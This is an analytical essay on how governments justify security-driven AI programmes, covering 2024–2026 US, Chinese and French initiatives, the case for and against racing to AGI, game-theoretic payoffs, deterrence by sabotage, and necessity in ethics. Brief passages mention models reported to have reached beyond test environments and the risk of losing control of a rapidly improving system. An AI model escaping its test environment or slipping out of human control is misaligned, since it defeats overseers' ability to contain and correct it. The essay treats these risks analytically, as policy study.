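# Justifying security-driven state AI development: necessity, order and legitimacy

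## What a security-driven state AI programme is

A security-driven state AI programme is a government effort to build, direct or control advanced artificial intelligence (AI), justified mainly as protection against threats. The threats may come from a rival state, from criminals who use the technology, or from AI systems that act in ways nobody intended. A defence ministry that trains its own models so that no foreign supplier can cut it off has such a programme, but a tax office that buys a chatbot to answer letters faster and at lower cost does not. Most real cases are harder to classify, because governments often cite jobs, science and national security together. In these cases, security is the main justification if removing the threat would leave the government with no reason for its secrecy or for its powers over companies.

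Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Neither has an agreed test, so a government that promises to reach AGI first may have to decide for itself what counts as AGI. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, which includes ordinary prediction software. An American official who speaks of leading in Super Intelligence may mean products already on sale. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new statutory definition.

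A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into wide use in *Superintelligence* (2014). Rivals can copy better missiles or learn to live with them, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could stop its rivals from ever catching up. Whether AI could give anyone such a lead is disputed, but even the possibility changes how governments think about coming second.

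### Degrees of state involvement

A government can do a great deal about AI without building any. Its least involved role is as a customer. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The department got tools for its own work, while the companies kept their models and continued to decide what to train next.

The state has more say when it funds research, because it picks the problems. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced that it would put more than $2 billion into a campaign called AI Next, with university and company researchers doing much of the work.

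Public debate most often blurs the step from coordinating firms to compelling them, which two American presidents' orders on nearly the same activity illustrate. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. A company that withheld its test results was breaking the law. Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, then signed another on 2 June 2026 that created a review of frontier models (the most capable ones) before release. This review is voluntary, as PPC Land reported in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, though a company that declined it would lose goodwill in Washington.

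At the far end, the state owns a single central project, pays for the facilities, decides what to build and controls who may know about it. The standard example is the Manhattan Project of the Second World War, in which the US Army owned the plants and the bomb even where private contractors ran the work. None of the AI programmes described below has this form.

These degrees matter because each needs a different amount of justification. Buying software requires a budget and a fair tender. Compelling a company means overriding its refusal, and a central project adds secrecy and gives very few people possibly enormous power. An argument that justifies buying software may be far too weak to justify a central project.

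### The United States, 2024 to 2026

American officials have borrowed the language of the central project but have mostly used lighter instruments. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on relations with China, brought the idea into official discussion in its annual report of November 2024. Its leading recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating that would oblige suppliers to fill the project's orders before others. These measures resemble the Manhattan Project less than the name suggests, and amount to buying on a very large scale with some compulsion of suppliers. The commission can only advise, so its recommendation does not create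 a programme.

A year later Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which does create one. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the Secretary of Energy must use the national laboratories to join researchers, supercomputers and scientific data in one system, and must build a "closed-loop" platform for experiments, in which results feed back into the AI that helps plan the next trial. The Energy Department also had to find computing resources for the work and catalogue suitable datasets within 120 days, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, opens with a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, and the administration promised gains for national security through better materials, semiconductors, quantum technology and energy. At the launch,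 Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, in remarks quoted by ExecutiveGov. The state is building AI on public machines here, but the AI is for scientific research, and none of these duties lets the department tell a private laboratory what to train.

The events of autumn 2026 belong much lower on the scale. On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gives the state no new power over any company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported the signing in the context of a series of disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached beyond test environments. Companies that sign are to keep internal controls on their models' capabilities and behaviour, with attention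 to cyber, biological and chemical risks. They are also to have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for seeing that problems are fixed. The signatories added that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. No law yet requires these steps. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the parties did not agree on a government-appointed auditor or a common method of testing.

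Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a post on his own social network. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He serves with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. According to the post, which Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces in full, the Force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

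What the Force may actually do is harder to establish, because the White House released little detail at the start. Hindustan Times, in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, drew on press reports of a charter. On that account the Force will:

- examine risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, along with biological threats;
- work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department and other agencies on recommendations for a better government response;
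- consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards;
- report to Trump within 120 days on these risks, on civil liberties, on standards for advanced models and on the costs of too much regulation.

These are powers to study, convene and recommend. *Who is Jay Clayton?* (Financial Express) makes clear that the Force will not be a research laboratory, and *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* (El Cronista) found nothing in the early announcements that lets it enforce the accord. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), by 16 October the Force had begun work and told laboratories to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But a legal duty to report is reportedly something the charter asks the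 Force to consider. Until such a duty exists, the instruction seems to rest on political pressure and whatever powers the member agencies already hold.

The Force's own legal basis is also thin. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the Force to the executive order of 29 September, but that order deals only with the change of name and the definition. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who welcomed Clayton's appointment, complained that "we still do not know what authority this new role will have" (MeriTalk, *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

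The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force is a different kind of body, because prosecutors can compel people. Attorney General Todd Blanche set it up in a memorandum of 13 October, and the department announced it on 5 November. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in National Law Review, lists the functions set out in the memorandum. The task force organises the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI, sorts out overlapping investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It also writes guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, and advises on legislation. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, though ExecutiveGov reported that they may skip this step in an emergency. Blanche's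 stated aim is to keep American technology out of the hands of hostile states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

All this reorganises powers the department already had, and creates no new offence or licence for AI developers. The new body also absorbs the Artificial Intelligence Task Force that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, announced on 9 January 2026. That appears to be the unit Trump had ordered a month earlier, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), solely to challenge AI laws passed by individual American states. If so, the same office that pursues foreign spies may also sue a state government for regulating AI too strictly.

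Much of this could still change. The Super Intelligence Force's report is due in February 2027. Engadget, in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, expected the Democratic majorities elected in November 2026 to investigate what the AI companies had done over the previous two years.

### China and France

China's founding text is the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In it, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, citing growth, better public services and national security together. It also noted that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and concluded that China had to seize the initiative.

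China's government at first relied on coordination. In late 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as national leads for self-driving cars, city management, medical imaging and speech, respectively. But the state can also use compulsion. The National Intelligence Law of the same year obliges organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company that the government coordinates is in a weaker position than an American company that receives a stern letter from Clayton.

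France offers a third kind of reason. In 2024 its armed forces ministry created AMIAD, a defence AI agency that builds systems with its own engineers, and the ministry ordered a classified supercomputer to go with it. The ministry says it wants France to master the technology itself so that the country does not depend on other powers, and it does not promise world leadership. This small agency is closer to state ownership than anything the White House announced in autumn 2026, but its declared ambition is the most modest of the three. The extent of a state's involvement in AI therefore does not show how much it hopes to dominate.

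### Rivalry and the language of security

The Chinese planners cited the strategies of developed countries, and seven years later the American commissioners cited China. Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma. One state's measures for its own safety make other states feel less safe, so they arm in turn, and the first state ends up facing the danger it feared. This can happen even if no government is aggressive, because each sees the other's capabilities but cannot be sure of its intentions.

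Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition applies to AI. In the White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told officials to look for grant money for developers of AI that detects software vulnerabilities. The purpose is to protect American systems, but the same tool can help someone fix vulnerabilities or exploit them, and a planner in Beijing has to allow for both. France's wish for independence may alarm its neighbours less than an American promise of dominance, but a classified supercomputer looks much the same from outside whatever reason its owner gives for building it.

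Securitisation is a different idea, about how a subject comes to count as a security matter. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security* (1998). In their account, someone with standing declares that something of great value faces a threat to its survival, an audience accepts the claim, and the government then takes measures it could not have taken in normal politics. The term applies whether or not the threat is real, and governments have securitised both real and imaginary dangers. Rita Floyd's just securitisation theory concerns when securitisation is morally right.

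The American case of late 2026 meets only half of this definition. Clayton gave a security reason for his new post, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", above all because of adversaries. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", as Hindustan Times reported, and said that the existing criminal and civil courts could deal with any wrongdoing. So the administration treats losing the lead as a threat, plays down the danger from the technology itself and, so far, says it doesn't need exceptional measures. Having already described second place as a grave danger, it would find it easier to ask for such measures later.

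### Three separate questions

People often conflate three questions about these programmes that need separate answers. One is whether a programme is prudent, meaning that it would make the country safer than the alternatives would, with acceptable drawbacks. Clayton's remark about being first is an answer to this question, and evidence about rivals, accidents and arms races is directly relevant to it.

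A programme can serve a country well and still be morally impermissible because it wrongs other people. Suppose a state could secure its lead in AI by disabling the power grid of a rival's cities. Even if the plan worked, it would cut power to hospitals, and its success would not settle whether a state may do that to civilians. Less dramatic programmes raise the same issue when they impose risks on foreigners who had no say in them or subject citizens to surveillance.

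The remaining question is who has the right to decide. During the Manhattan Project, the Roosevelt administration hid the purpose of the spending from nearly all of Congress. A person may think the project was both wise and permissible and still object that so few people chose it for everyone. An elected legislature can also approve a foolish programme after a full and open debate. Representative Lori Trahan's objection that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress was partly about who should decide, and that part would stand even if all the Force's recommendations were sound.

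Public opinion is relevant to who has the right to decide, but it doesn't settle the question. In a Quinnipiac University poll, which Hindustan Times cited from Bloomberg, 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI. This is evidence of what people would accept, but how much their acceptance counts depends on the theory of legitimacy used. Clayton told the *Journal* that being first would help the government to deal with the risks "on behalf of the American people". Events may confirm or refute his forecast that being first would help, but even a correct forecast would not support the claim to act on the people's behalf.

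## The security argument for state AI development

Clayton's remark that the risk of not being first is high compresses an argument with several steps. In full, it runs:

1. Advanced AI may soon give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A hostile state with that advantage would be a grave threat.
3. A rival is racing to build such AI, or will race.
4. Racing improves a state's own chance of getting there first.
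5. No safer course would protect the state as well.

The argument's five premises are all claims about prudence, and its conclusion is that the state should race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a government as racing if its decisions about frontier AI serve mainly to get it to AGI first. Such a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

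Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). The premises don't explain why the government should get involved, since private companies could do the racing. Aschenbrenner argued that it should because American laboratories guarded their work so badly that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model. He wanted the laboratories to be locked down quickly and to work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

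### Would the advantage be decisive?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to work like billions of automated scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. His main illustration is the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers over the Iraqi army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems began to improve AI very quickly.

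Iraq, however, had no nuclear weapons. A state that could destroy the whole Chinese army but only most of China's nuclear missiles would still put its own cities at risk by attacking. The Gulf War is no evidence for Aschenbrenner's response to this difficulty, which is to predict that better sensors would find submarines, tiny drones would sabotage launchers, and robot factories would make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

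In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection for the research organisation RAND, the political scientist James Fearon says that predictions that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence are probably wrong. He points out that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power must get an enormous number of things right the first time, without a full-scale rehearsal. The defender can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its moves by a secret coin toss. If its missiles can no longer get through, it can smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon cannot prove that deterrence will survive a technology nobody has seen, but he shows how much an attacker would have to be able to do to gain a decisive advantage.

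Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask how large the lead would have to be. In their example, AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but gain little over one only slightly behind. Followers can also keep up by training their own models on a leader's outputs or by stealing its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. AI companies stood at about step two or three on a five-step security scale, where the top step means keeping out the best-resourced state hackers.

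An intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, might turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone could copy the system, and a state could cite this as a reason to race. But people are also most likely to lose control of the system in that scenario, and if they did, no state would hold the advantage.

The first premise is only that AI *may* be decisive, and that limited claim holds. Even a small chance of permanent subjection is worth great effort to avoid. But anyone who reasons this way must give the same weight to small chances of catastrophe from the race itself.

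### The rival's intentions

Few critics dispute the second premise. Aschenbrenner describes a dictatorship that could last indefinitely because its robotic police never mutiny and its lie detectors are good enough to find every dissenter. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power, and that it might leave other countries alone. The premise still holds, because a government can't let its people's safety depend on the goodwill of a state able to crush them.

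Beijing can accept the same premise about the United States. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) cites an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. That essay alone would give a Chinese planner enough evidence that an American lead would be a threat.

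On the third premise, Aschenbrenner claimed in 2024 that China would race once its leaders understood what was at stake, and that it could compete. He did not claim that it was already racing. He argued that Chinese factories could make chips that were good enough, if less efficient, that China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and that it could steal the algorithms it lacked. These points are evidence that China was able to compete, but little evidence of what its government had decided.

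Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum look at behavior in 2025 and find no race to AGI. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor the public evidence on investment pointed to a race for AGI. Their account is now slightly out of date on the United States, where Clayton speaks openly of being first, but neither the Genesis Mission nor the Super Intelligence Force is a project to build AGI.

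Supporters of racing will reply that a government which waits for proof of a secret programme may get it too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer with a version of the security dilemma, in which racing can persuade a rival that mutual restraint is hopeless, so predicting a race helps to bring one about. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they think no such certainty exists. This leaves a gap, because a government with good evidence that its rival is 90% likely to race regardless is in nearly the same position as one that is certain.

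### What racing brings with it

The fourth premise, that developing AI faster makes a state more likely to win the race, is open to doubt because rivals can interfere. Katzke and Futerman set out a dilemma for an American project. If foreign spies can get in, rivals will get its results, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. If spies can't get in, rivals may decide they have to stop the project by force.

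On this account, a state could avoid that attack in three cases, none of them attractive. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the state would have no race to win. It might hide its progress, though data centres and power supplies of the required size are hard to conceal. Or its rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety.

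Great-power war is therefore the first of three dangers they find in the racing argument's own assumptions. A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent might risk a limited strike on chip factories or data centres while it still can. They cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because war games only show what players do under the game's rules. But Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, at least in the early stages.

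The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat the armed forces of a great power would be just as dangerous to its owner if it stopped obeying. To gain a decisive lead, it would also have to improve so fast that its developers had little time to work out how to control it. They don't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slower progress in AI would mean slower progress in safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI stays safe as long as the level of capability a developer can handle stays above the level it has built. Tests can show when a developer is about to exceed what it can handle, but this is no use if the developer cannot risk stopping. Dung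 and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. So even though advanced models help safety research, it does not follow that getting them sooner would help.

Aschenbrenner agrees that a neck-and-neck race could end in disaster. His answer is for the United States to be two years ahead, so that it can spend, say, six months of its lead on safety at a critical moment. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thinks a two-month lead would be too short for any of this.

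This is the best case for racing on safety grounds, but it depends on an American lead over China that the rest of the argument makes doubtful. Racing is most urgent when the rival is close, and Aschenbrenner himself thinks China has a clear path to getting close. Better security might preserve the lead, but Katzke and Futerman expect a secure and growing American lead to provoke an attack.

The third danger is concentration of power. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled the winning system would have the same advantage over the country's own citizens as over foreigners. This is a prudential problem too, because a country that races to avoid unaccountable rule by a foreign power might end up under unaccountable rule at home.

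### Speed in the open

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, defends speed on different grounds in Kreps and colleagues' collection. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when every state knows that something powerful is coming but can't tell how far the others have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union faced crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply uncertain about each other. Shortening that period would leave less room for miscalculation. She also expects AGI itself to ease tensions by showing leaders how a rival might interpret a blockade or sanctions before they order them.

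Her argument applies only if other governments can follow the progress, through published test results, the scale of training runs or the energy a data centre uses. A classified central project would not meet this condition. She wants states to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever gets it first, but she admits that a state which reveals its progress may lose ground to one that hides it.

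Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is the danger. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were typically giving outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a written policy that let it relax its safeguards if competitors did. One result he fears is a "flash war", in which automated weapons and defences react to each other faster than any person can intervene.

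Brundage's evidence comes from commercial rivalry, and a government with no product to sell could in principle be more patient. But a government that believes the first two premises has far more to lose by coming second than any company does. It also has strong reasons to hide its work, while Kreps's argument depends on openness. Her argument therefore supports fast, visible development but offers little support for a secret race.

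### When restraint pays

How a state should act depends partly on what its rival will do, and a simple game makes this precise. Two states each choose whether to hold back or race. Each gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it alone races, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back.

Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. A government that is 80% confident that its rival will hold back expects 3.2 from holding back and 2.8 from racing. At 50% confidence, it expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it should race.

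Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, so the practical problem is how to create that confidence.

Now suppose that a state that races alone gets 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* at every value of *p*. Each state does better by racing, even if it is sure that the other will hold back. So both race and get 2, when both could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and greater confidence in the other state doesn't solve it. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing a state that races.

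The same calculation applies to the payoffs in the two papers against racing. The last column gives the probability of the rival's restraint above which holding back is better.

| Version of the game | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Hold back above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Larger prize | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | never |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | never |
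| The same, with the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | never |
| The same, with doubts about the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | never |
| The same, with the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into their numbers beyond the order. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and racing remains the better choice. They then lower the value of racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer dominant. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it still does at least as well as restraint whatever the rival does. Restraint becomes the better choice only after they add the benefits of cooperation, so on their own figures the case against racing depends on cooperation being achievable.

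The value of racing alone, which distinguishes the two games, could have been made to depend on the dangers as well. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, and each possibility lowers that value.

Which game states are actually playing depends on several facts. If a lead would last and could defeat nuclear forces, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint. A high chance of losing control would make racing alone worth less. The game also depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. The physicist Arthur Compton, considering the chance that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. For someone who thinks that way about AI and believes a mutual race would probably end in extinction, such a race is worse than defeat, so holding back is the better choice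 even against a rival that is certain to race.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a state that would rationally make the opposite choice. It estimates a 10% chance of fatal loss of control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the state does not. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as the worst outcome, so it builds. It would decide differently if it put the risk of losing control at 25%, or if it thought it could survive a Chinese victory. Nobody has measurements that would settle either probability.

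Governments also act according to the game they think they are in. If Washington sees a trust dilemma and Beijing sees a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing will race, and once Washington realises this it has reason to race too.

### Treaties, sabotage and regulation

The fifth premise is that nothing safer would work as well. The obvious alternative is an agreement to hold back, which Aschenbrenner calls fanciful. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. In AI, he argues, a state that broke a treaty and got a few months ahead might win outright, and the temptation would be too strong.

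Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma neither side wants to cheat. Inspection only has to keep each side confident enough in the other to cooperate, and the worse the race looks, the less confidence they need. They accept that states could not police AI in general, because military and civilian uses are too hard to tell apart. A superintelligence project would be easier to spot, since it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. It might become much harder to spot if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites, or with far less computing power.

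The reply works only if the game is a trust dilemma. If a state could win outright by cheating and keep control of what it built, a treaty would need severe penalties as well as inspectors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for penalties.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes relying on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They argue that any great power would try to stop a rival from seeking dominance through AI. It would start with espionage, then tamper with training to make the model perform badly. If that failed, it could openly attack power and cooling systems, and finally fire missiles at the data centre. Because each state expects this response, none dares to try. They call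 the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

If they are right, the fourth premise fails for the project the 2024 commission recommended. Satellites would easily find a superintelligence compound in the American desert, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Burying the data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and rivals could sabotage it throughout.

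Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this kind of deterrence could provide more time, but they are unsure that it is wise. Sabotage can disable a data centre, but it doesn't stop better algorithms and chips from spreading, and these may eventually make the largest centres unnecessary. If AI helps defenders keep hackers out, missiles may be the only way left to threaten a data centre. A state might then bomb one belonging to a nuclear power because it had misjudged what was running inside.

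Deterrence also works only on governments that already believe in it. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon did, but no government has seen a superintelligence or knows which training run would produce one. The threat is therefore much vaguer than the threat in nuclear deterrence.

All of these alternatives still require the state to be involved in AI. Sabotage requires spies and cyber units, and a treaty requires inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to track advanced chips and pay attention to where companies build data centres. A country that gave up racing and adopted their plan would still have a security-driven state AI programme. The objections to racing therefore don't apply to much of the security case for state action.

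On prudential grounds, the best-supported part of the security case for state AI development is protecting model weights from theft. Aschenbrenner wants this protection in order to win the race with China, and Brundage wants it in order to keep dangerous systems away from terrorists and reckless states. It is useful whether or not China is racing. The case for a secret national sprint is much weaker, because it holds only if winning brings a decisive advantage, the rival can neither copy the work nor stop it, and the system stays under control even when developed at full speed.

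In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that governments have come to treat removing safety rules as necessary to win the AI race. He thinks this belief lasts because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example that fits his claim about companies. OpenAI argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's prospects in the race with China.

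OpenAI's argument about copyright is convenient for the company but may still be right. However, the five premises don't show that any particular rule should be removed. To justify removing a rule, someone has to show that it slows frontier development enough to affect the lead, and that this part of the lead is worth more than whatever the rule protects. Aschenbrenner, who accepts all the premises, concludes that laboratories need far stricter security, which would cost them money and lose them talent. An official who took the race as seriously as he does would impose some expensive duties on AI companies as well as remove others.

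## Necessity as a moral and legal justification

The security argument is about prudence, so a government can settle it by comparing advantages and disadvantages. A government that says it has no choice is instead pleading necessity, the claim that a state can meet a grave threat only by doing something that would otherwise be wrong or unlawful. It needs this plea only for such acts. If it trains a model on its own computers with money that parliament approved, it has to show that the money is well spent, but it does not need to plead necessity.

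A plea of necessity can succeed only if the government had no lawful way to prevent the harm. Suppose intelligence officers learn that foreign hackers are trying to steal a company's best model, and the government wants to seize the company's data centre without legal authority. The seizure could be useful because it makes the theft less likely, urgent because the hackers could succeed by Friday, and advantageous because it gives the government a model that its rivals lack. It would still be unnecessary if the government could stop the theft lawfully, by having the company disconnect the machines for a week or getting a judge to sign an order on Thursday. People often mistake urgency for necessity because a short deadline does rule out some lawful alternatives.

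### Reason of state and dirty hands

Niccolò Machiavelli, a Florentine diplomat, wrote in *The Prince* (1513) that a ruler among people who are not good must learn "how not to be good" and use that knowledge as necessity requires. In his *Discourses* he added that when a country's safety is at stake, its citizens should do whatever secures its survival and freedom, without considering whether it is just or cruel. Later writers called this doctrine reason of state. It holds that the survival of the state gives rulers reasons that override ordinary morality.

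This justification is open to abuse because the ruler also decides when survival is at stake. In August 1914 Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality Prussia had promised by treaty to respect, and the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. The army wanted to cross Belgium because that was the fastest way into France, so the chancellor was presenting a military advantage, possibly a large one, as a necessity.

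In *Political Action* (1973), the political theorist Michael Walzer accepted Machiavelli's lesson but denied that necessity removes the wrong. He imagined a politician who wins office on a promise to end a colonial war and flies to the colony to negotiate. Rebels there have planted bombs in apartment buildings, timed to explode within 24 hours, and a captured rebel leader probably knows where they are. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders the leader tortured. On Walzer's view, he does what he ought to do and is also guilty of a moral crime, which is what it means to have dirty hands. Giorgini (2023) argues that politicians cannot avoid this problem because they bear final responsibility for decisions with grave public consequences, and that anyone who wants clean hands should therefore stay out of politics.

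Utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, find this incoherent. They say that if torture was the best option available, the politician has reason to regret it but not to feel guilty. Walzer answers that a rule still stands when someone has good reason to override it. The tortured man has a complaint against the state even if the bombs were real, and a theory on which the decision was in no way wrong cannot account for that complaint.

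A more practical objection is that guilt is a light burden for a leader. Walzer says that a leader's willingness to bear it is the only evidence he can offer of his goodness, but outsiders can't check what a leader feels, and a skilled politician can fake anguish. The idea of dirty hands gives citizens a reason to prefer leaders with scruples, but it doesn't establish when a leader may do the terrible thing.

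### Supreme emergency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer later took the idea of dirty hands, though not the term, into his work on war. *Just and Unjust Wars* (Walzer 1977) sets conditions for one extreme case, the deliberate bombing of civilians. Walzer took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill, who had used it to describe Britain's position in 1939. It means a danger so close and so terrible that a state may override the ordinary moral limits in war. Both conditions must hold, so a distant danger does not qualify however terrible it is, and neither does the prospect of an ordinary defeat, in which a country loses territory or its government falls. Walzer's later essay *Emergency Ethics* describes the danger as a threat to a community's deepest values and its collective survival.

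Walzer's main example is the British bombing of German cities. After France fell in June 1940, Britain could attack Germany itself only with bombers, which were too inaccurate to hit targets much smaller than a city. A British study of August 1941 found that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Walzer concluded, with some hesitation, that an imminent Nazi victory might have justified bombing cities in that period. But according to the summary of his argument in The Past's *War Classics*, nothing could justify the continued mass killing of German civilians once Germany was retreating and clearly going to lose. Most of the Germans killed in the bombing died in those later years.

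How close a danger is in time probably should not matter in itself. The legal scholar Paul Robinson imagined a kidnapper who announces that he will kill his prisoner in a week. He brings food every morning, which gives the prisoner a daily chance to kill him and escape. The threatened death is days away, but it would be perverse to tell the prisoner to wait for the last morning. On this view, closeness is only a rough sign that no other way out will turn up, since the last chance to prevent a danger can come long before the danger itself.

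The requirement that a danger be close can also be too easy to meet, because the people judging it are frightened. Churchill spoke of a supreme emergency months before Germany attacked France.

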